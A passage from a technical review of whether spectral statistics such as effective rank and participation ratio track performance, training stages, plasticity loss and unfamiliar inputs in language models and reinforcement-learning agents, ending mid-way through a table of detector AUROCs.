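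### Do low-rank weights make a language model worse?

Late in training, Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters get worse at predicting text. One hypothesis, proposed in several papers, is that the unembedding matrix causes this decline. The effective rank of that matrix, which is a statistic of weights rather than activations, falls sharply at about the same time.

To test this, Atharva Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. The models follow the design of OLMo, an open model family, and have 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The researchers varied the amount of training text, batch size, weight decay and learning rate, and computed the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix from its singular values.

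Across all 108 models, those with a higher rank tended to have a lower loss (the error in predicting the next token), with a correlation of −0.70. When Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for the training settings, the correlation was −0.13 and no longer significant. Models with 28 million parameters and almost the same loss had ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum.

The training settings moved rank and loss in different ways:

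| Change in training | Effective rank of the unembedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| More text | Rises | Falls |
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models, can fall in larger ones |
| Learning rate kept higher at the end | Rises | Rises |

These opposing movements are better evidence than the partial correlation. Because the settings changed the rank, controlling for them removes most of the variation in rank and would hide any harm a bad setting did by lowering it. The smallest models performed best with weak weight decay, which gave them the lowest ranks. This would be unexpected if low rank were the main cause of poor performance.

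Kulkarni and colleagues also rebuilt the 14-million-parameter Pythia model almost exactly, but ran attention and the feed-forward block one after the other instead of in parallel. This model neither got worse nor lost rank. Another version, trained on less text with small batches, gradually lost much of its rank but didn't get worse either. They conclude that low rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for the late decline. The second model does show that it isn't sufficient, but none of these models declined with its rank intact, so low rank could still be necessary.

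These models are tiny by current standards, and the link may be stronger in larger ones. Among the 75-million-parameter models, the correlation after controls was −0.48, the only significant result across the six sizes. That group had only 18 models, so the result justifies little more than repeating the study at a larger scale.

### Activation spectra of finished language models

The same study also measured activations, using the last token's state at the final layer. Across the 108 models, a higher effective rank went with a higher loss (correlation 0.77), the opposite sign to the correlation for weights. This correlation was also mostly due to model size and amount of text, and it fell to −0.01 after the researchers removed the linear effects of both. Adding the rank to a prediction that already used size, compute and text explained less than 1% more of the variance in loss.

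In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) examined eight released models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They ran each model on 100 instructions, pooled the tokens' final-layer states and computed the effective rank and participation ratio of their covariance. They also computed the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which isn't a spectral statistic. They repeated this for several prompt lengths and kept the highest effective rank, the highest participation ratio and the lowest entropy.

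All nine correlations between these measures and three benchmarks were negative, from −0.32 to −0.75. Higher-scoring models therefore tended to have more concentrated activations, as in the 108-model study. But only one correlation, which involved next-token entropy, was significant, even without correcting for the number of tests.

The sign of the relationship may be partly an artefact of normalisation. Chakraborty and colleagues divide both spectral measures by the number of eigenvalues, which equals the model's width when the sample is large. With a spectral exponent of 1, the participation ratio is 3.4% of the width for 1,000 units but only 1.2% for 4,000, so the wider model looks more compressed. RankMe has the opposite problem, since it makes the wider model look richer.

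Chakraborty and colleagues present the profile as a supplement to benchmarks, arguing that it reveals differences that the scores don't show. For example, Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B score about the same on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but Mistral's activations have a much higher effective rank and participation ratio. The researchers interpret this as two different strategies for reaching the same answers. It could equally mean that the measures reflect something unrelated to reasoning.

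Their best evidence that the differences matter comes from a task they designed, in which a model continues a sequence of symbols such as DYDYDY. Models with a lower effective rank or participation ratio did better, and this held after controlling for size (correlations of −0.82 and −0.90). But they built the task with these measures in mind. On an independent task, closing nested brackets correctly, the correlation with effective rank was −0.69 and weakened to −0.55 after controlling for size. Neither was statistically significant. With eight models, five of them from one family, a real effect of moderate strength would be hard to distinguish from chance.

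The checks on the method are useful however one interprets the correlations. The models' order by participation ratio on ten prompts was almost uncorrelated with their order on 1,000 prompts (a correlation of 0.05), but 100 prompts gave almost the same order as 1,000. Limiting the extreme values of the five most variable units didn't change the order. But taking the lowest effective rank over prompt lengths instead of the highest roughly reversed the models' order.

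### Comparing inputs to one model

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Yanhong Li, Ming Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that models predict text better when they spread their vectors more widely. This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who deleted leading directions. They measure dispersion as the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the final-layer states of different texts. Dispersion measures how widely the states spread, not how many directions they spread in, so it can disagree with effective rank, as similarity did for the metaphors about time.

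The main experiment compares inputs, although the summary sounds like a claim about models. The researchers took 100,000 passages of 512 tokens, sorted them by how well one model predicted them, and grouped them into bins of 100. Better-predicted bins had more dispersed vectors. This held for ten models from five families, on encyclopaedia articles, news and medical papers. In the one model they examined layer by layer, the pattern was stronger in deeper layers.

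A likely reason is that models compute next-token scores directly from the final state. To make confident predictions, a model must give different texts different states, because it has to assign high probability to different next words. When its predictions are uncertain, it favours the same common words each time, so its states look alike.

They found the same trend with the Vendi score, the exponential of the Shannon entropy of a similarity matrix's eigenvalues. With cosine similarity, this score is effective rank without centring, so it also falls when all the vectors point in similar directions. The matching result shows that the trend doesn't depend on one formula, but not that it holds for the centred spectrum.

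Yanhong Li and colleagues then tested whether dispersion tracks correct answers. They ran three Llama models on multiple-choice questions and, for each model, mixed questions it got right and wrong in varying proportions into sets of 100. In the 8-billion-parameter model, dispersion on MMLU rose steadily from 0.080 when every answer was wrong to 0.140 when every answer was right. The model's perplexity on the questions hardly changed, so the rise wasn't just due to how predictable their wording was. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, dispersion rose only from 0.693 to 0.711.

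The mix of inputs is described as fixed, but the question sets were not matched by topic. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and if a model fails mainly at a few of them, the questions it gets wrong will be less varied. Low dispersion could then reflect the questions rather than the model's difficulty with them. Balancing the subjects in each set would settle this.

The same data show how badly dispersion ranks models. These are the values for sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

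| Questions | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.051 | 0.130 | 0.119 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.052 | 0.123 | 0.105 |
| HellaSwag | 0.033 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| IFEval | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.704 |
| QuAIL | 0.192 | 0.117 | 0.081 |

The 8B model has the highest dispersion on only one of the five tests. On QuAIL, a reading test, the smallest model's dispersion is more than twice the largest model's.

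Researchers can use some labelled questions to convert dispersion into an estimate of the same model's accuracy on the same dataset. On MMLU, these estimates missed the true accuracy by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points on average. But fitting the conversion took 20% of the questions, or roughly 2,800 if they came from the standard test set, and choosing the type of curve took another 10%. The share of right answers among 2,800 random questions would usually be within about one point of the true accuracy. The conversion would therefore be useful only if it still worked on later batches of different difficulty.

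To compare models, the researchers use another quantity, computed from weights. For mathematics, they add the average distance between the unembedding vectors for digits to the average distance between those vectors and the ones for everyday words. This sum ranked nine Qwen models in exactly the order of their accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. These models are easy to tell apart because they include several sizes and some versions specially trained for mathematics. The researchers recommend the sum only as a coarse filter within a model family.

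They also ran an intervention, which is rare in this literature. They trained a small GPT-2 with an extra loss term that pushes final-layer states apart. On Wikipedia text, the extra term lowered perplexity after 1,000 steps from 111.3 to 108.2 at the highest learning rate and from 83.0 to 82.0 at the lowest, which gave the best results. When they trained on Wikipedia and code together and pushed only the two domains apart, the term lowered perplexity at the lowest learning rate from 166.9 to 155.2 on Wikipedia and from 22.1 to 20.5 on code. Spreading the states out can therefore help, at least early in training. But a model with a perplexity of 80 has barely started learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fully trained model would benefit.

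### Comparing layers of one model

Developers often reuse a language model's hidden states for search or classification, and have to choose which layer to take them from. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 text-embedding tasks and found that intermediate layers usually gave better features than the last one. Matrix entropy within a prompt often dips in these same layers. Skean and colleagues suggest that the best layers balance compressing the input with preserving information about it.

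However, a first token with massive activations can produce most of that dip, and a correlation across layers is weak evidence anyway because most quantities change smoothly with depth. If accuracy in a 24-layer model follows a simple arch that peaks in the middle, any unrelated quantity with the same shape and a peak three layers later would correlate with accuracy at 0.72. An entropy rule for choosing layers therefore needs to beat always choosing the middle layer, preferably on models where the best layer isn't in the middle.

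Chakraborty and colleagues found an extreme form of the dip in all eight of their models. Effective rank and participation ratio fell to the lowest possible value in the middle layers, meaning nearly all the variance lay along one direction, and rose again near the end. The Qwen models started high, while the Llama and Mistral models were low from the first layers. Because every model reaches the minimum, these measures can't distinguish good models from bad ones in the middle layers, even though those layers are often the best source of features.

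In 2025, Emily Cheng and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result: five language models had a phase in the intermediate layers where intrinsic dimension was high. These layers were the first whose states worked well for other language tasks, and their states also predicted the corresponding states in other models well. Models that entered this phase earlier tended to predict text better.

The two results can both be true. Cheng and colleagues used the last token of each text, so the first token's massive activation wasn't in their data. They also measured distances between near neighbours, which depend on local structure, while a participation ratio depends mostly on the few directions with the most variance. A middle layer can therefore have many local degrees of freedom while one token dominates its covariance. Neither result supports a general rule that the best layer is the most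 compressed or the most expanded.

Dispersion has a similar problem as a guide to layers. Yanhong Li and colleagues used it to choose between two states in the last block of GPT-2 models for looking up similar contexts in a memory. In the 117-million-parameter model, dispersion was 0.83 after attention and 0.24 after the feed-forward block. Choosing the state with higher dispersion was right, since earlier work had found that states after attention work better for this purpose. But Timkey and van Schijndel showed that three units account for nearly all of the cosine similarity in this model's final layer. The low value after the feed-forward block probably reflects those units, and it would be worth checking whether removing them makes that state as useful as the one after attention.

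### An alarm for collapse

Rank is most informative where collapse is a real risk. Among the 32 self-supervised networks in the 260-model study, stable rank correlated with accuracy on all six datasets, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.89. Among the 209 supervised networks, the correlation was significant on only three datasets, and on one of those it was negative. Self-supervised training has to counteract collapse, so a low stable rank can mean that something has gone wrong. Supervised training has no comparable reason to spread features out, so a low stable rank can just mean that the network has sorted its inputs into compact categories.

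Low rank can also be a sign of problems that the loss doesn't show. Some of the 4-million-parameter models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained had a good loss despite an extremely low unembedding rank. These models performed far worse after the researchers quantised them, storing their weights at lower precision to save memory, while models with high ranks mostly kept their performance. This result concerns weights rather than activations, and it was much less consistent in the 75-million-parameter models.

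However, false alarms are common. Kulkarni and colleagues advise against stopping a training run because its rank is falling, since some of their best models had fairly low ranks. In the middle layers of a language model, an effective rank near 1 is normal and usually comes from the first token.

Effective rank can also fail to detect collapse. Suppose a network gives every input the same vector of length 10, plus a little noise with a total variance of 1 spread evenly over 1,000 directions. This is almost complete collapse, but after centring the effective rank is 1,000, the highest possible value. Without centring, it is 1.13. A check for collapse should therefore compare the total variance with the squared length of the mean before computing effective rank.

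## Do they mark the stages of training?

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids some of the problems of comparing finished models, because the width and architecture stay fixed and a researcher can feed the same texts to every copy. But nearly everything else about the model changes during training, so a statistic can correlate closely with training progress and still reveal no more than the step count does.

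### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues studied this question in checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and two OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. They ran 15,000 sequences of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through every checkpoint. They then computed effective rank and the spectral exponent from the final-layer states of each sequence's last token.

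The models' prediction error fell almost steadily, but effective rank changed direction twice. It dropped sharply at the start, while the learning rate (the size of each weight update) was still rising to its peak. It then grew two- to threefold, and finally declined as variance concentrated along the leading directions. The same three phases appeared in intermediate layers, and with other datasets, sample sizes and sequence lengths.

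To see what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared them with a lookup model. To predict the next token, the lookup model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training corpus and counts which tokens followed it there. In 72% of cases that stretch was at most four tokens long, so the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities measures how closely the language model follows the statistics of short phrases. This correlation rose during the expansion phase, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

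Accuracy on SciQ, the multiple-choice science exam, improved during both expansion and compression of the spectrum. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options, improved mostly during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn short phrases during expansion and learn to combine information across longer contexts during compression.

The scoring could also explain part of the contrast. A TriviaQA answer usually has to be entirely correct to count. If an answer has four tokens and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting them all right rises from 6% to 66%. A gradual improvement can therefore look like a sudden one tied to a particular phase.

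Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank, at −0.64 to −0.89 in five Pythia models and −0.62 in the smaller OLMo-2 model. This relationship did not hold throughout training, because accuracy and effective rank both rose during the expansion phase. The sign of the overall correlation therefore depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase.

### A toy model with the same phases

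Li and colleagues also built a model simple enough to analyse. It multiplies each input by one matrix to get d features, then multiplies the features by another matrix to get a score for each class. The classes correspond to tokens in a vocabulary. They trained the model with the same loss as a language model.

The toy model goes through all three phases only if some classes are much more common than others and there are fewer features than classes. If either condition is missing, the feature space expands and then levels off. Language models meet both conditions, since some words are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the model's width.

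The common classes separate first, and the leading directions of the two matrices align. The feature space then expands as predictions for those classes become more confident. When the rare classes start to separate, no unused directions remain, so the model reuses existing ones. After about 200 steps, the leading eigenvalue grows faster than the second, and effective rank falls.

Part of the explanation is a theorem that each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its current size. For this to produce compression, the constant of proportionality must be larger for the leading direction. In the theorem, the constant can differ between directions because it depends on how the current errors line up with each one. If singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by 10% per step, they reach 5.2 and 2.6 after ten steps. Their shares haven't changed, so effective rank stays at 1.65. If the smaller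 one grows by only 5% per step, effective rank falls to 1.35.

The toy model shows that ordinary gradient descent can produce this sequence without any change in the data, but not that the same mechanism operates in a transformer, which is nonlinear and has inputs that overlap far more than the theorem assumes.

### After pretraining

Li and colleagues followed one 8-billion-parameter Llama model through the three post-training stages of the Tülu 3.1 recipe. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces answers that a program can check.

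The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. After 2,400 steps, the model's pass@16 on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, was higher than at the start of the stage, but its pass@256 was lower. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

This reversal can happen when a model becomes more reliable on some problems and stops finding rare solutions to others. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at any k, while one that solves every problem 1% of the time scores 15% at pass@16 and 92% at pass@256. Li and colleagues link the loss of variety to the fall in effective rank. However, they measured rank across different texts and variety across repeated answers to the same problem, and these can change independently.

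The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is also indirect. When checkpoints of the smaller OLMo-2 model were fine-tuned on Anthropic's dialogue data, starting from a later checkpoint improved the fit to similar dialogues but not to a different set of instructions. On those instructions, the win rate against a model fine-tuned on data closer to them fell from 14% to 9%. The later checkpoints had higher effective rank, but they had also been trained on far more text.

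### What else changed

Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational". The initial collapse coincided with the rise in the learning rate. In both model families the learning rate then fell for the rest of training, so compression coincided with shrinking updates. The number of tokens seen, the size of the weights and the confidence of predictions also changed throughout. Any of these could affect both the spectrum and accuracy.

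Agreement among the Pythia models is weaker evidence than it looks, because their developers trained every size on the same text in the same order. The sequence isn't peculiar to Pythia, since it also appeared in OLMo-2, which was trained on different data with a different learning-rate schedule. But no model in the study was trained a second time from a different random start, so it is unclear how much the timing of the phases varies by chance.

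The post-training results come from a single chain of stages, and the objective, the data and the starting model all changed from one stage to the next. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to train several copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts with different objectives.

The weights of the Pythia models don't obviously go through the same phases. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) measured the effective rank of the matrices through which attention and feed-forward blocks write their outputs. The rank settled early in the larger models and kept falling in the smaller ones. They also compared activations at each checkpoint with those at the end of training. By 20% of the way through training, the similarity was about 0.7 to 0.8 (out of 1) in the 2.8-billion-parameter model but only about 0.5 in the two smallest.

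Layers whose weights kept a high effective rank tended to settle earlier. For attention, the correlation ranged from 0.73 to 1.00 across the five model sizes, but for feed-forward blocks it was 0.63 in the smallest model and 0.11 in the largest. Diehl Martinez and colleagues call the relationship purely correlational.

### Feed-forward spectra as a progress meter

In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) tracked the spectra inside feed-forward blocks while training GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models from scratch. They measured the spectra before and after each block's nonlinearity, the step that lets the block compute more than a weighted sum. The nonlinearity usually spread variance over more directions, raising both spectral entropy and the participation ratio.

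Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 models with eight feed-forward widths and compared the spectra with validation loss at checkpoints within each run. The correlation between participation ratio and loss was −0.97 to −0.99 at every width when the ratio was measured before the nonlinearity, and −0.85 to −0.95 when it was measured after. They recommend the spectral measures for monitoring training without a validation set.

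High correlations with loss are easy to get during training, because loss falls steadily and many other quantities rise steadily. For example, if loss is proportional to the step number raised to the power −0.1, its correlation with the logarithm of the step number between steps 1,000 and 41,000 is stronger than −0.99. A spectral measure is useful for monitoring only if it predicts something that the step number doesn't, such as an unexpected rise in loss.

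The final values of the measures also correlated strongly with perplexity across the eight widths in most of the architectures tested. But a wider block tends to have both a higher participation ratio and a lower perplexity. Some of the correlations disappeared in architectures without normalisation layers. In two of these, the correlation between perplexity and spectral entropy before the nonlinearity was only 0.03.

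Changing the training recipe can shift the spectrum as much as progress through training does. The participation ratio before the nonlinearity collapsed in early layers with the optimiser AdamW, but stayed high in almost every layer with another optimiser, Muon. A value that is normal under one optimiser could therefore be a sign of trouble under the other.

A higher participation ratio isn't reliably better either. Jha and Reagen tried three ways of constraining the feed-forward weights in models without normalisation layers. The one that pushed the participation ratio above 600 gave the worst perplexity, 3.12, while one that kept it near 200 gave the best, 3.00. They acknowledge that the measures don't directly predict performance on downstream tasks.

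Their results also have the opposite sign to those of Li and colleagues. Higher dimensionality went with lower loss inside feed-forward blocks, but lower dimensionality mostly went with higher accuracy in the last token's final state. Both results can be true because the matrices come from different parts of the network and contain different tokens. Researchers therefore can't assume that a rule about rising or falling rank in one location applies in another.

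### A failed reinforcement-learning run

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) report a more controlled test in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*. They applied GRPO, a common method for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that operates web pages and had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. GRPO samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

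None of the 18 configurations reliably improved the agent on 11 simple web tasks, and higher learning rates made it worse. The researchers then measured effective rank at layer 35, near the end of the network, using nearly 2,000 stored states.

| Training after fine-tuning | Success | Effective rank at layer 35 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | About 9 |
| Middle learning rate | 33% | Near 1 |
| High learning rate | 0% | As high as before, or higher |

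An alarm based on falling rank would detect the partly damaged agent but miss the collapsed one, which had stopped working completely. Measuring how often a model's most probable next token matches the original model's is simpler and would detect both. Gan and colleagues found that this agreement fell in the damaged agent and reached zero in the collapsed one.

They located the damage by copying some of the original weights back into the trained model. On tasks of intermediate difficulty, restoring the attention weights raised the damaged agent's success rate from 11% to 37%, and restoring the feed-forward weights raised it to 40%. Restoring the embeddings, which had changed the most, raised it to only 14%, while restoring random sets of weights raised it to 19% on average. Restoring any single group of weights failed to repair the collapsed agent. These experiments show which weights carried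 the damage in the first agent, but not that the fall in rank caused it.

The same method did work on ten other tasks. Gan and colleagues chose tasks on which the original agent succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most probable one. The best run raised success from 20% to 42%, while effective rank rose from 6.9 to 7.1. A run that reduced success to 12% had a rank of 3.2. They conclude that rank rises and falls with skill in this model, but an increase of 0.2 in a single checkpoint is weak evidence that it rises. The increase is also an exception to the fall in rank that Li and colleagues saw during reinforcement learning.

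The link did not hold in an 8-billion-parameter version. At learning rates that damaged the smaller model, the larger model lost most of its late-layer effective rank, which fell to about 2, but its most probable token stayed the same in 78% to 95% of states. Its predictions changed far less than the fall in rank would suggest, though Gan and colleagues go too far in describing its output as untouched. Changing up to 22% of the top predictions could matter over a long series of actions.

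### Grokking and the overfitting that can follow

In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly, performs poorly on new ones for a long time, and then improves abruptly. These stages are unusually clear, so they are useful for testing a spectral measure.

In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin trained three small networks far beyond this point. The networks learned to classify handwritten digits, add numbers modulo a fixed value, and combine pairs of facts. In all three, accuracy on new examples eventually fell while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Prakash and Martin call this later stage anti-grokking.

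They analysed weights rather than activations. For each layer, they shuffled all the entries of the weight matrix, computed the spectrum, and counted the eigenvalues well beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge. Shuffling keeps the values but destroys their arrangement, so any outliers that remain must come from the values themselves, such as a few extremely large weights or an average far from zero.

In the addition network, the results were:

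| Stage | Accuracy on new examples | Outliers per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 40% | 0 |
| After grokking | 97% | 0 |
| Anti-grokking | 68% | 4.9 |

The count didn't detect grokking, since it was zero both before and after. It did distinguish the stage before grokking from anti-grokking, which look alike from accuracy alone because the network fits the training data and does poorly on new data in both. The digit network followed the same pattern. With weight decay, it had fewer outliers and lost less accuracy.

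The outliers don't simply reflect overfitting, since replacing one with random values often had little effect on accuracy and sometimes reduced it further. Prakash and Martin also found many outliers in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, but without accuracy curves for those models, they couldn't tell whether anything had gone wrong. They treat these outliers as a reason for further testing, not as evidence of harm.

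### Rank collapse in deep reinforcement learning

Researchers were once enthusiastic about rank as a training diagnostic, then began to doubt it. The enthusiasm began with value networks, which estimate how much reward an agent will collect if it takes a given action. Such a network usually learns by bootstrapping, meaning its training targets combine the next reward with its own earlier estimates.

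Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the effective rank of the last hidden layer's activations fell as deep reinforcement learning networks trained. They defined effective rank as the number of leading singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of all the singular values. On Atari games, it often ended between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units. The agents' performance generally fell along with it.

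The evidence went beyond correlation. When the network trained on rewards that agents had actually collected, without bootstrapping, the rank didn't collapse. With bootstrapping, it collapsed even when the network was reinitialised before each round of fitting. Adding a penalty that discouraged collapse improved performance on Atari games when agents learned from fixed data.

One reason, in a simplified version of their theory, is that each round of fitting keeps only a fraction g/(c + g) of the signal along a direction, where g is that direction's eigenvalue and c measures how strongly training favours smooth solutions. A direction with g = 9c keeps 90% and one with g = c keeps 50%. If we ignore the new rewards that enter each round, ten rounds leave 35% of the signal along the first direction and 0.1% along the second.

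*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested the link over a much wider range of settings. Agents with higher rank performed better when the comparison was limited to one algorithm and a narrow range of learning rates, but the relationship disappeared and almost reversed when more models and settings were included. Some agents with collapsed ranks had excellent scores, and some with high ranks scored poorly.

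Changing the activation function from ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, to the smoother tanh raised the final rank by about 67. Rank correlated with performance in ReLU networks but mostly not in tanh networks. A ReLU unit can "die", outputting zero for every input, and each dead unit lowers the highest possible rank by one. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the late collapse, and probably the poor performance, to these dead units.

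In the same experiments, higher rank did not always mean better performance. A strong auxiliary loss prevented rank collapse but made the agents play worse. Agents trained to imitate the recorded behaviour had much higher ranks than value-based agents, yet scored lower. Imitation agents could also lose rank at large learning rates, so bootstrapping isn't the only cause of the collapse.

Rank still followed a recognisable pattern when other factors stayed fixed. It fell to a very low value within a few updates, rose as the agents learned more complex behaviour, and sometimes collapsed again as performance failed. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, but there the final decline accompanied better question answering.

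Rank worked for choosing between trained agents only at certain points in training. Gulcehre and colleagues measured regret, which is lower when the chosen agent is closer to the best one. After 2 million steps, choosing the learning rate with the highest rank gave an average regret of 0.24, while choosing the one with the fewest dead units gave 0.45. After 20 million steps, rank gave 0.40 and dead units gave 0.25.

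### Loss of plasticity

Researchers have since studied the narrower question of whether low rank explains why some networks lose the ability to learn new tasks, known as loss of plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists low effective rank among the main warning signs, along with inactive units and sharp curvature in the loss.

Some results fit this view. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) presents a method that kept networks able to learn and kept their rank close to that of networks trained from scratch. But *AltNet* (2025) describes the cause of plasticity loss as unknown. It cites earlier work showing that, for every proposed sign, researchers can construct cases where its correlation with plasticity loss vanishes or reverses.

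*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network can have nearly maximal rank and still be unable to learn. Its example is a network with one hidden layer, whose features for n inputs cover n − 2 of the n possible directions equally. The output weights are all zero, and the new task requires a combination of only the two missing directions.

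Gradient descent adjusts the output weights according to how well each feature matches the current errors. Here every feature is perpendicular to the errors, so the output weights don't change. The hidden weights don't change either, because their gradient is multiplied by the output weights, which are zero. The network therefore doesn't learn at any learning rate. A sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights can, with high probability, remove nearly all of the error in one step.

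Computed from singular values on 100 inputs, the effective rank is 98 for the stuck network and about 88 for the random network, which can learn. The random network's rank is lower because its features share a large common component.

Wang and colleagues built this case as an illustration and don't suggest that training normally produces it. They propose measuring the gradient on the new task instead, combining its strength with its consistency across batches of data. On two standard tests, this measure was more reliable than earlier ones at ranking checkpoints by their ability to learn. Unlike a spectrum, it needs labels from the new task, but without them no measure can show whether the task requires the missing directions.

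### Recognising a stage in a new run

A researcher would need a rule fixed in advance to identify the stage of an unfamiliar run, and none of these studies provides one that works across settings. A single value of effective rank can't identify the stage, because the same value can occur during both expansion and compression. Gulcehre and colleagues found low ranks both in agents with the smallest learning rates, which had barely started learning, and in agents with the largest, which had already passed their peak.

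The direction of change helps, but a peak becomes visible only after the rank has started to fall, and the rank may later rise and fall again. Li and colleagues found signs of further expansion and compression late in the training of the larger OLMo-2 model. Diehl Martinez and colleagues' similarity measure can't be computed during a run because it needs the final checkpoint.

Gan and colleagues came closest to testing the rule on new cases when they moved from 4 to 8 billion parameters, and it failed. For a fuller test, researchers would choose a rule using some runs and apply it to others with different learning-rate schedules, without looking at those runs' accuracy. The rule would have to beat predictions based on the step number, learning rate and loss.

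To separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the training stage, researchers could also take a checkpoint from the middle of the expansion phase and continue training two copies on the same data. One copy would follow the planned schedule, and the other would use a sharply reduced learning rate. If effective rank fell at once in the second copy while TriviaQA accuracy stayed the same, the fall would reflect the lower learning rate and not a new stage of learning.

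Rank is more useful when a developer repeats the same training recipe many times, because earlier runs show what the rank curve normally looks like. If a new run departs from that curve, the developer has a reason to inspect it. The developer would still need to check the outputs, since the agent that failed completely in Gan and colleagues' experiment had a healthy rank.

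## Do they detect unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers?

A single input produces one vector per layer, and one vector has no spectrum. To flag a strange question or a wrong answer from a spectrum, a researcher needs vectors from a batch of inputs, a window of tokens in one text, or several sampled answers to the same question. The spectrum of a batch can show that the mix of inputs has changed, but not which input is unusual. A window belongs to one text, but its spectrum depends on how many tokens it contains. Sampling ten answers means generating about ten times as much text as producing one.

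### What a shift does to a batch

Suppose familiar inputs have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, and the batch is large enough to ignore sampling error. The participation ratio is 100. Now shift half the batch by 10 units along one direction. The halves lie 5 units on either side of the new mean, which adds 25 to the variance along that direction:

participation ratio = (99 + 26)² / (99 + 26²) ≈ 20

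Effective rank falls less, to about 63. If the whole batch shifts by 10 units, centring removes the shift and the participation ratio stays at 100. If only one input in a hundred shifts, the ratio falls to 99. An alarm based on the participation ratio would therefore miss both a single strange input and a complete change in the input stream.

The layer may have many more than 100 units, so a new kind of input could occupy 100 entirely different directions. A batch of only new inputs has a participation ratio of 100 if its variance is also 1 in each of those directions. A batch with equal numbers of old and new inputs then has a variance of 0.5 in each of 200 directions, so its ratio is 200. A shift can lower the ratio, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on where the new inputs lie and how many of them are in the batch.

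### Detectors that use directions

All of these shifts are easy to detect if the researcher has stored the mean and eigenvectors of the familiar data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the familiar mean, relative to the usual spread in each direction:

distance² = Σ cᵢ² / λᵢ

Here cᵢ is the input's coordinate along the i-th eigenvector, measured from the mean, and λᵢ is the variance of familiar inputs along that eigenvector. If the data are Gaussian, a familiar input in the example has a squared distance of about 100, give or take 14. An input shifted by 10 units has a squared distance of about 200, far outside that range. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues used this distance to find unfamiliar images, with a separate mean for each class the network could recognise.

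The formula needs the eigenvectors as well as the spectrum. It is also sensitive to sampling error, because dividing by the eigenvalues amplifies errors in the smallest ones.

ViM, which Haoqi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the residual, the part of a vector that lies outside the leading directions of the familiar data. The residual is zero for familiar inputs and has a length of about 10 for the inputs in 100 new directions. ViM compares the residual with the classifier's scores for the known classes, so an input looks unfamiliar when its residual is large and no class fits it well.

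RankFeat, also from 2022, uses the activations from a single image, which form a matrix because a convolutional network computes a vector for each position in the picture. Song, Sebe and Wang noticed that this matrix tended to have a larger leading singular value when the image was unfamiliar. RankFeat subtracts the leading component and judges whether an image is unfamiliar by how strongly the network still favours any of its classes, rather than by the singular value itself.

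These three methods were built for image classifiers with a fixed list of classes, so they need some adaptation for language models.

### EigenTrack

In *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, Ettori develops a detector called EigenTrack. After each generated token, EigenTrack joins the hidden states of several layers into one vector and stacks the vectors for the most recent tokens. From the eigenvalues it computes 22 numbers, including the spectral entropy, the sum of the five largest eigenvalues and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network processes these numbers token by token and outputs the probability that something is wrong.

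Ettori tested it on the web questions (familiar) and European Union legal texts (unfamiliar) described earlier. The results below are AUROCs, in percent. An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Method | LLaMA 1B | LLaMA 3B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 85.5 | 89.2 | 92.4 |
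| Cosine distance | 81.9 | 87.7 | 92.0 |
| ODIN (adjusted output probabilities) | 80.1 | 84.2 | 92.1 |
| Energy score (from output scores) | 83.2 | 85.2 | 89.0 |
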